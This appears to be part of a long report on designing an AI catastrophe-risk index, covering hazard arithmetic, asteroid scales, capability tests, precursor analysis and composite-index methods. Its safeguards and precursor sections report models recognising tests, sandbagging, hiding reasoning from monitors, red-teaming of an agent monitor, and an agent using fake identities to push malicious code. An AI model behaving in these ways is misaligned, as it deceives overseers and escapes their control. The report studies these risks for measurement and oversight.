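Forecasts with different end dates can be compared by converting them to yearly hazards. If the hazard is h every year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. That must equal 1 − P, where P is the cumulative probability. Solving for h gives:

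h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The expert panel's 2% over the 24 years to 2050 works out to about 0.08% a year. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade works out to more than 1.05% a year. Amodei did not indicate a period for his 25%, which would be 2.8% a year over ten years, 0.95% over 30 years or 0.29% over a hundred.

The formula assumes that the hazard stays constant. The panel's figures nearly fit that assumption, since 0.3% by 2030 works out to roughly 0.075% a year, and the rest of its 2% to about 0.086% a year from 2030 to 2050. Hubinger's view does not fit it. He called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. A hazard of 0.01% this year that doubled every year would pass 5% in the tenth year and add up to about 10% over the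 decade. Converting that 10% to a constant annual rate gives 1.05%, which is about a hundred times this year's hazard. Turchin and Denkenberger also say that a single annual probability cannot represent exponentially growing risks such as AI. An index should therefore estimate the coming year's risk directly where it can, and use the formula only to compare other people's forecasts.

A cumulative probability with a fixed end date also falls as the date approaches, even if the annual risk stays the same. If that risk is 1%, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is 21% in 2026 but 10% in 2040, and newspapers would report that the risk had halved. A rolling window, such as "within the next ten years", avoids this problem.

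A single outcome can refute a probability only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, but repeated outcomes provide more evidence. If the yearly risk of catastrophe were 25%, the chance of ten years without one would be under 6%, so a decade without a catastrophe would count heavily against that estimate. It would hardly count against an estimate of 1%, which gives a 90% chance of the same result.

### Expected loss

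Insurers calculate an expected loss by multiplying the frequency of an event by its average cost. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) starts from a standard insurance model in which events occur randomly at a steady average rate and each causes a loss of random size. If catastrophes occur at a rate of 0.1% a year and cost $500 billion on average, the expected loss is $500 million a year. A rate of 0.01% and an average cost of $5 trillion give the same expected loss, although the larger disaster would be much harder to recover from.

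If the index's maintainers value eight billion lives at $10 million each, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction adds $80 billion to the index and outweighs everything else. The index would then mostly reflect the dollar value assigned to a life and a tiny probability that nobody can measure.

The keepers would also need a list of possible events. *Dark Speculation* argues that nobody can write a complete list for AI, because some of the harms are still unimagined. It proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. Repeating the exercise would gradually add events to the list.

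The US Treasury already does part of this for terrorism. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe its annual "data call", in which insurers must estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack, and propose a version for AI. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

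The Treasury asks insurers what an attack would cost if it happened. Their answers give estimates of severity but not frequency, which is the main point of dispute about AI. Insurers have little evidence about frequency. EconoFact notes that they lack reliable data on large AI losses, and that OpenAI reportedly could not buy as much insurance as it might need.

A market might supply the missing probability. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high yield, but investors lose their money if a predefined disaster occurs. The yield would reflect investors' estimate of the disaster's probability, plus a reward for bearing the risk. Like insurance, though, the bonds couldn't supply a useful probability for extinction.

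If actual losses averaged well above or below an expected-loss figure over many years, that would show the figure was wrong, but a single year with few losses would be almost no evidence either way.

### Capabilities and base years

Distance to a capability threshold is much easier to check. Suppose the keepers choose 50 tasks that an AI system would have to complete to design a dangerous pathogen, and the best model completes 40. The reading is 80%, and if the model completes only 30 when someone repeats the test, the reading was wrong. But Chin treats such a capability as a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, because the same skill also serves medical research. Better screening by the companies that sell DNA could make an attack less likely without changing the reading. Test results are useful inputs, but they measure only part of the danger.

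A base-year index sets the danger in, say, 2026 at 100 and reports later years relative to it. People who disagree about the level might still agree on the change. For example, someone who starts at 0.08% a year and someone who starts at 1% could both accept that the danger has doubled. A reading of 200 would be false if the danger had risen by only half. But a voter who sees only the 200 cannot tell whether the danger in 2026 was large enough to worry about.

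The yearly hazard is the best headline number, with separate figures for, say, an event that kills ten million people, one that kills a tenth of humanity, and extinction. Insurers and legislators could use the lower thresholds. Each figure could appear with its change since a base year.

### Asteroid ratings

The keepers also have to choose how to display the indicator. A percentage has a clear meaning, though many people find it hard to tell 0.08% from 0.8% at a glance. With a score from 0 to 100, some readers would mistake a 60 for a 60% chance of catastrophe. A clock face shows only that disaster is near, and Turchin and Denkenberger think the Doomsday Clock communicates "only emotional impact". Ordered levels, like hurricane categories, lose detail, but the keepers can attach advice to each level.

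Astronomers rate the hazard from asteroids on the Torino scale, which Richard Binzel of MIT devised and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999. Its ordered levels run from 0 to 10 and combine the probability of a collision with the energy of the impact. Binzel's original paper, *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, recommends always giving the date of the encounter along with the number. Under the revised wording on NASA's page *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, a collision chance of 1% or more is level 3 if the impact could cause local destruction and level 4 if it could devastate a region. At levels 8 to 10 the collision is certain, and the levels differ only in the damage.

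This ordering involves a value judgement. A certain strike that destroys one locality gets an 8, while a very close encounter that might cause a global catastrophe gets a 7. Multiplying probability by damage would often reverse the ranking.

The Torino Scale's wording had to be revised. Level 1 originally meant "events meriting careful monitoring", which astronomers understood as routine work and the public took as a sign that scientists were worried. In *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005), Binzel said the scale was frightening people, "exactly the opposite of what was intended". The revision changed the descriptions but not the calculations. Level 1 is now "a routine discovery", and levels 3 and 4 warrant public attention only if the encounter is less than a decade away.

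The asteroid 2024 YR4 was a serious test of the revised scale. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024 (Borzych, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, 2025). The asteroid reached level 1 within three days. By 28 January the chance of impact in December 2032 had passed 1%, and since the object was probably more than 50 metres across, it moved to level 3. That triggered the first asteroid warning to the United Nations outside an exercise. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and was below 1% two days later. NASA then lowered it to 0.004% (*Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025), and the rating returned to 0.

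The rise in asteroid 2024 YR4's estimated impact probability was justified, because each observation ruled out some of its possible orbits and, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains, a growing share of the remaining orbits led to an impact. Later observations ruled out nearly all of the orbits that did. Three centres independently calculated the probability, and their peak estimates were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%.

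Long before 2024 YR4, Benny Peiser, a British critic of the asteroid scales, objected that they flag objects before the orbital data are good enough. In *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, he argues that the central issue is the reliability of the data, rather than probability or size. 2024 YR4 partly supports him, since it spent three weeks at level 3 and then turned out to pose no real threat to Earth. But astronomers could hardly have kept quiet about a 3% chance of impact. Printing a grade for the quality of the evidence beside the level would meet much of his objection, and an AI index would need such a grade even more.

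Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which compares an asteroid's chance of impact with the background chance of an impact at least as large in the same period. The background chance of an impact of at least 10 megatons within eight years is about 4%, so one asteroid of that size with a 3% chance of impact would nearly double the risk. AI catastrophes have no background rate that could be used for a similar comparison.

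### A warning that works

Publishing a rating of AI risk could lead governments or companies to act, and their action could prevent the catastrophe. Publishing a rating for an asteroid does not change its orbit. "Nature already has settled the question," according to a remark in IFLScience, and astronomers only had to find out the answer.

Suppose the risk over ten years is 20% under present policy and 2% if governments respond strongly, and there is a 75% chance they will. A forecast of what will happen is then 6.5%, which is a quarter of 20% plus three quarters of 2%. A forecast conditional on present policy is 20%. Both are correct, but a legislator who sees only the 6.5% might conclude that no response is needed, which would push the risk toward 20%.

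The conditional figure, which assumes that present policy continues, is more useful for deciding what to do, but nobody can check it once the policy changes. If governments respond and the decade passes safely, supporters and critics will disagree about whether the warning worked or the danger never existed. The index's keepers would also have to define present policy, for instance as the laws in force and the safeguards companies have published by a given date. An index should give both this figure and the forecast of what will happen, under separate labels. The forecast can be checked against events to build a track record, and the difference between the two figures shows how much depends on a response that nobody has yet made.

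Turchin and Denkenberger ask forecasters to state whether a probability assumes any attempt at prevention. Their own estimates assume that nobody tries to prevent the risk and that no other catastrophe happens first. Present policy includes at least some safeguards, so the first assumption is more pessimistic than the current situation.

### A colour scale for global risks

Turchin and Denkenberger modelled their scale on the Torino scale, which rates individual asteroids, but used it to rate a whole class of danger, such as all asteroids or all of AI. They matched six colours to six levels of response that Tonn and Stiefel had proposed.

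| Colour | Chance of human extinction in 100 years | Matching response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Imminent | Extreme war footing | World war about to begin |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, sweeping regulation | AI control problem |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Programmes on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcanic eruption |
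| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | Sun becoming a red giant |

They argue for wide bands because precise figures would be meaningless, and because the right response is often the same across a wide range of probabilities. Preparations for an asteroid with a 5% chance of impact, for example, would be much the same as for one with a 25% chance.

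The paper's rating of AI shows a problem with its method. AI is rated red, but the more detailed chart puts unaligned AI at 1% to 10%, which is in the orange band. Under the paper's method, experts can adjust a colour for severity, and can even agree on red when they cannot estimate a probability. Later evidence about the probability therefore cannot show that the colour should have been orange.

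The bands are also too wide to track AI risk from year to year. The risk over a century could rise fortyfold, from 0.2% to 8%, and the colour would still be orange. The scale does separate the expert panel's estimate from Hubinger's. At a constant hazard, the panel's 0.08% a year comes to about 8% over a century, which would be orange, and Hubinger's 1.05% comes to about 65%, which would be red. This comparison is rough, because the panel's catastrophe need not kill everyone.

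## Which evidence should go into the index

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the people who maintain an index have to estimate the yearly hazard from indirect evidence. A catastrophe would usually require a system capable of the damage, safeguards that fail, someone who gives the system the chance to act, and a society unable to contain the result. Researchers can measure each condition to some extent, and real incidents show how often several of them coincide.

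### Dangerous capabilities

In a capability test, researchers give an AI system a task that would help an attacker, or help the system escape its operators' control, and record whether it succeeds. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, summarises two years of such tests on more than 30 systems, the newest from October 2025. Systems completed apprentice-level hacking tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% by the end of the period. The length of the cyber tasks they could finish half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, doubled roughly every eight months. The success rate on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a system tries to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

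One of the institute's biology results bears more directly on catastrophe because it measures what people can do with a model's help. The institute asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with a leading AI model as for those with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. But written instructions are an early step toward a weapon. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so the result doesn't mean that attacks are 4.7 times as likely.

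These figures are now more than a year old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more recent one from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, and said this was at the upper end of what its existing tasks could measure.

A test saturates when it becomes too easy to tell strong models apart. If the best model completes 49 of 50 tasks, its successor can gain only one more, however much stronger it is. Anthropic describes a test of reproducing research results on which models went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. An index built on such tests would level off while the danger kept growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".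 The index's keepers should record a saturated result as a lower bound, such as "16 hours or more", and add harder tests before the old ones saturate. Running the old and new tests on the same models for a while would let them join the two series.

High scores can also exaggerate what models can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial of six models on the research group's own everyday tasks. None met the standard the group expects of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular coding test. An attack plan that scores well with an automatic grader might fail in practice just as often, though nobody can safely test this.

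### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities could grow faster than safeguards or laws. The extent of this automation deserves a separate input, since testing today's model doesn't show how soon the next one will arrive.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three measurements that AI companies could publish, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. The measurements cover how much of AI research and development is done by AI (the R&D Automation Index), how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), and how a company divides its computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads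 the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. This extrapolation is weakly supported because it relies on a short series from one company.

The share of research work that AI performs is also an unreliable guide to how fast research is progressing. If AI does its share instantly and people take as long as before to do the rest, research goes twice as fast at a share of 50%, five times as fast at 80% and ten times as fast at 90%. A ten-point rise therefore matters far more when the share is already high. And if AI mostly adds experiments that people would not have considered worth running, its share rises but progress hardly changes.

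METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

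The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was also uncertain how far the faster progress on tests carries over to the wider world.

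Forecasters still reacted strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. The one who expected this soonest had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. If the people maintaining an index had been equally impressed, the index would have jumped in November because of one study at one company, and they would need to disclose that.

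An easier approach is to ask a company's staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed such a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

### Safeguards

Safeguards include training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out those requests, and monitoring what agents do. Evaluators can measure a safeguard by having experts attack it and recording how much effort they need to get past it. For some kinds of malicious request, the UK institute found that this effort differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart. It also found weaknesses in every system it tested.

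An average across companies would misrepresent the risk of misuse, because an attacker can choose the weakest model that is good enough for the job. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove, were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones in the external data that the institute cites. Even an excellent filter at one company may therefore delay misuse by less than a year. For misuse, an index should record the easiest way to obtain a dangerous capability.

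Monitoring matters more for loss of control. Companies monitor their agents partly by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, and a model that could control this text could hide a plan. METR tested how well four models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning. In April 2026 it reported that a little extra training had raised their success on unfamiliar tasks from 2.9% to 8.8%. It is reassuring that the rate is still low, but less reassuring that so little training tripled it.

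METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities and that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting live systems. METR has not verified the fixes.

All such tests become less informative if models can recognise them. In November 2026 three researchers writing in METR's *Notes* compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

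Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 2% of them. A successor that behaves just as badly in situations it takes to be real, but recognises 95% of tests, will misbehave in only 0.5%. An index would record this as a fourfold improvement. Models could also hide their abilities. The UK institute found that some can deliberately underperform when told to, though it had seen no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. The index's keepers should publish an estimate of how often the model recognises tests beside every behavioural score, and give the score less weight as that rate rises.

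### Deployment

The same model is more dangerous when more people use it and when it can act without asking for approval. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The company reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

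An agent fixing a shop's website and an agent with access to the code that trains the next model pose very different risks, so the danger does not rise in proportion to the number of sessions. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report*, catastrophic harm from misaligned models is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. Hours of customer use are therefore a poor measure of loss-of-control risk, though they may be more relevant to misuse and accidents. A better input would be the number of agents that can take hard-to-reverse actions without a person's approval, with AI companies' own agents shown separately. Companies would have to supply these counts.

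### Precursor events

A precursor event is a real incident that completed part of the path to a catastrophe. The nuclear industry has the best-developed method for learning from such incidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after an outside review urged it to make more use of operating experience. Nuclear plants must report certain faults and shutdowns, and the programme's analysts screen the reports for events that brought a reactor closer to core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt.

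The analysts then apply a model of that particular plant. The model contains the sequences of equipment failures and operator errors that would end in core damage, with a probability for each step. The analysts mark whatever actually failed as failed, leave the rest at its usual probability, and calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too.

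In a simplified plant with made-up numbers, a storm cuts off outside electricity. Core damage follows only if three more things go wrong: both diesel generators fail (1 in 500), the steam-driven pump fails (1 in 50), and engineers do not restore power in time (1 in 5). Multiplying these probabilities gives the storm a score of 8 in a million. If one generator was already out for repair and the other fails 1 time in 25, the same storm gets a score of 160 in a million, twenty times as high, although in both cases the plant lost outside power and got it back without core damage.

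The Commission treats an event as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. For a fault that lasted weeks or months, the analysts calculate how much it raised the probability over that time. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Nobody was hurt, but the Commission estimated that the fault had raised the probability by about 6 in a thousand.

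The index can start from the many AI incidents already reported. Epoch AI reports that AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in its website in three incidents in October 2026, while another organisation was running an alignment test. Bot Mutiny describes a more elaborate case, in which Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities during a UK AI Security Institute test and used them to press a real GitHub maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute's investigations found no evidence of harm outside the test.

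Much of the nuclear method would work for such cases. Investigators can reconstruct what an agent did, list the steps it completed and identify the defences that remained. METR has already examined the behaviour, reasoning and collaboration of agents in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. An index could record, for example, that an agent got past two of five barriers, which would be far more informative than simply counting the incident.

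The conditional probability is harder to estimate, because AI has no equivalent of the plant model. A reactor has a known design, and engineers have decades of data on how often its pumps fail. For AI, there is no agreed list of the paths from a misbehaving agent to a catastrophe, and there are no failure rates for the later barriers. If three barriers remain and each fails one time in ten, the incident scores one in a thousand, which makes it a significant precursor by the nuclear standard. If each fails one time in a hundred, it scores one in a million and barely counts as a precursor. Reasonable experts could accept either failure rate. Multiplying the rates is also less safe for AI than for reactors, because a capable agent that gets past one barrier might look for weaknesses in the next.

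For now, the index's keepers could have several groups estimate the missing probabilities independently and publish the whole range. Even rough estimates would help rank incidents, provided the groups made the same assumptions for every incident.

### What the reporting laws will supply

Mandatory reporting should eventually make incident counts depend less on press coverage, but at first it will distort them further. If twenty near misses happen every year, and companies disclose five of them before a reporting law and fifteen after it, the count triples even though the danger hasn't changed.

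California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Starting 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours.

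California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- tampering with or stealing a model's parameters, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

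Only the last of these categories clearly includes near misses. Stealing a model without hurting anyone falls outside the first, although it could be an important step toward catastrophe. The incident in which agents probed Epoch AI's website would probably not qualify either. The law will therefore produce a short list of serious events, but precursor analysis needs records of many minor ones, such as the faults that nuclear plants have to report even when nobody was harmed.

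The public will not see the individual reports. California's office will publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures, starting in 2027. That should be enough for a yearly count, but outsiders could not use it to reconstruct a sequence of events. The index's maintainers should start a new series when each law takes effect and count an incident only once if a company reports it in both states. They should also ask the states for a few more details, above all which safeguards failed and which one stopped the event.

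### Society's capacity to absorb harm

How much damage an attack does depends partly on its target. A released virus will kill fewer people where laboratories detect it early and hospitals have spare beds. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring such factors for whole countries in three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions such as population health and dependence on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond right after a shock, for example with emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

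The authors tried the framework on Australia. They found gaps in medical stockpiles and in the screening of purchases that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, but they did not attempt an overall score. Without an agreed ideal or comparable figures for other countries, they could not tell whether Australia's resilience was adequate. Their main source on health, the Global Health Security Index, dated from 2021, and they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. A 2026 figure is harder to find for resilience than for any other input.

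Such measures can also be very poor predictors of what happens in a crisis. The first Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness and Britain second. Both then had high Covid-19 death rates compared with other rich countries. It was easier to count stockpiles and written plans than to predict whether governments would act quickly or the public would follow advice. Some of the indicators that Gandhi and colleagues suggest are similarly far removed from what they are meant to measure, such as the number of GitHub users as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals.

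A national score is also a weak guide to global catastrophes, because a virus can spread from the least prepared country to all the others. Capacity changes slowly, so an index could update this input once a year. Hospital beds would make little difference against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone, so the index could use the input mainly to estimate how many attacks would grow past the threshold of harm.

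### Evidence that companies withhold

AI companies hold much of the best evidence about capabilities, safeguards and deployment. For example, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing.

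The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone scoring Anthropic's safeguards from the public version would therefore have scored them too high.

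Small omissions matter most near a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one for AI that has dramatically accelerated research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said the models might already have crossed the threshold.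 An index that recorded only "threshold not reached" would have omitted both how close the estimates were and METR's doubt that the threshold was still uncrossed.

METR's November assessment drew on much deeper access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and publishing the evidence could even increase the danger, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety, although it had proposed that companies measure three things for the public, including how they allocate computing power. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the public learns about AI's risks mainly from the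 companies themselves.

The index's maintainers cannot force a company to publish, but they can avoid rewarding it for withholding results. Suppose a company reports in spring that its monitors catch 95% of harmful actions by agents, and reports nothing in autumn. Carrying the 95% forward assumes that nothing has changed, and dropping the company from the average could make the index show less risk. A better rule would widen the range for the company's figure, perhaps to between 60% and 95%, until the company or an outside evaluator supplies a new one.

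## How to combine many measurements into one number

A composite AI index has to combine inputs measured in different units, such as hours, percentages and numbers of agents, into one figure. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It divides the work into ten steps, from defining the concept to designing the chart. Most of its examples rank countries, whereas an AI index would mostly compare one year with another. Change over time is difficult to handle at several of the steps, and the handbook lists it among the subjects that need more attention in later editions.

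An index of the danger from AI misuse might have three inputs, each scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more danger. Capability is how much the best publicly available model could help an attacker. Safeguard weakness is how easily an attacker can get past that model's protections. Exposure is how many people and systems an attack could reach. Suppose capability scores 90, safeguard weakness 10 and exposure 80.

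### Definitions, gaps and overlaps

The first step is to define what the index measures and how its parts fit together. In the example, a catastrophe needs all three conditions at once, because an attacker with a very capable model still fails if the safeguards hold. The keepers will use this definition to choose a formula and to decide what to leave out. The OECD handbook warns against mixing causes with results, as when an innovation index adds research spending to the number of new products. In an AI index, adding a company's spending on chips to the test scores of the models trained on them would be the same mistake.

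In the second step the keepers select data for their relevance and quality, and in the third they deal with missing values. Filling a gap with an estimate, which statisticians call imputation, is risky when the value itself affects whether it is reported. Rich households, for example, are less likely to report their income, and a company whose safeguards did badly in a test has a similar reason not to publish the result. Filling that gap with the average of the companies that did publish would probably make safeguards look better than they are, and no statistical test can detect that values are missing for this reason.

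Leaving a missing input out of an average also amounts to estimating it. If nobody knows the safeguard weakness score and the keepers average the other two inputs, they get 85, the same result as if they had scored safeguard weakness at 85. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, found an example in that index, which rates countries' risk of humanitarian crisis. Luxembourg has no figure for adult literacy, so the index averages the country's other communication indicators. That amounts to assuming that 95% of adults in Luxembourg can read, the same as in Malaysia.

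The fourth step is to check for overlap between inputs. If the index includes two hacking tests whose scores always rise and fall together, it counts hacking twice. But a high correlation doesn't prove that two inputs measure the same thing. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they might still describe different aspects of business. This check is weaker for AI because so many measurements have risen since 2023 that even unrelated ones will correlate from year to year.

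### Putting the inputs on a common scale

Normalisation, the fifth step, puts inputs with different units onto a common scale. Suppose the capability test records the longest hacking task a model can complete, measured by the hours an expert would need. Testers have tried five models, which scored 1, 3, 5, 10 and 11 hours. The developer of the 11-hour model uses it only internally, so the best public model scores 10 hours.

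Min-max normalisation measures how far a value lies between the lowest and the highest on record:

score = 100 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The public model scores 100 × (10 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 90. The main alternative is the z-score:

z = (value − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the values spread around their mean. Here the mean is 6 hours and the standard deviation is 3.9 hours, so the public model's z-score is about 1.0, meaning it is about one standard deviation above the mean.

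Now a company reports a new internal model that manages 19 hours. The public model's min-max score becomes 100 × (10 − 1) / (19 − 1), which is 50. The mean rises to 8.2 hours and the standard deviation to 6.0, so the public model's z-score falls to 0.3. The public model is as useful to an attacker as before, but its min-max score has dropped by 40 points. This lowers the average of the three inputs from 60 to 47, so the index shows less danger after a company has built a stronger model.

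The OECD handbook offers two ways to handle a result that breaks the record. The indicator's maintainers can recalculate every old score, which keeps the years comparable but changes scores that newspapers have already printed. Or they can fix the minimum and maximum in a base year, in which case the new model scores 180 and the public one stays at 90. The base-year method is better for AI, where new results break records every few months. A score of 180 looks odd on a scale meant to end at 100, but it causes no problem for an arithmetic mean.

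The choice of scale also affects how fast the index appears to rise. The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every eight months. Measured in hours, that growth gets steeper every year, but on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, it is a straight line. Two organizations with identical data could therefore publish one index that rises faster and faster and another that rises steadily, and the test results alone aren't enough to determine which tracks the danger better.

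### Averages and compensation

The sixth step is to choose weights and a formula for combining the inputs. With equal weights, the simplest formula is the arithmetic mean, (90 + 10 + 80) / 3 = 60. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is 41.6. A third option is to report only the highest score, 90. If attackers find a new way around the safeguards and the safeguard weakness score rises from 10 to 40, the arithmetic mean rises to 70 and the geometric mean to 66.0, but the highest score stays at 90.

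| Formula | Safeguard weakness 10 | Safeguard weakness 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Geometric mean | 41.6 | 66.0 | +24.4 |
| Maximum | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The formulas differ in how much compensation they allow, meaning how far a good score on one input can cancel a bad score on another. In the arithmetic mean, a five-point fall in safeguard weakness cancels a five-point rise in capability, whatever the starting levels. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so if safeguard weakness rises from 10 to 40, another input would have to fall to a quarter of its level to cancel the increase. The maximum allows no compensation, but it also stays the same when safeguard weakness rises from 10 to 40 if another input is already above 40.

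The OECD handbook illustrates the difference between arithmetic and geometric means with two countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on each. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, although life in the two places would be very different. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

The example's definition requires all three conditions at once, so the geometric mean suits it better. If safeguards were perfect, safeguard weakness and the geometric mean would both be 0, while the arithmetic mean would still be 57. But this also makes the geometric mean very sensitive to errors near the bottom of the scale. Suppose a model that recognises tests makes its safeguards look stronger than they are, so that measured weakness falls from 10 to 2.5. The arithmetic mean would fall from 60 to 57.5, but the geometric mean would fall from 41.6 to 26.2. Keepers of the indicator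 who choose the geometric mean should set a minimum for any score that rests on tests a model can recognise.

Some methods rule out compensation but still use more than the worst score. One, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, compares two years input by input. The year in which an input was worse receives that input's full weight, however small the difference, and the year with more total weight ranks as more dangerous. With equal weights, a year in which capability and exposure each rose by one point would rank as worse than the year before, even if safeguard weakness had fallen from 40 to 10. The method also only ranks the years, so a legislator couldn't use it to see how much the danger had grown.

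### INFORM's use of the geometric mean

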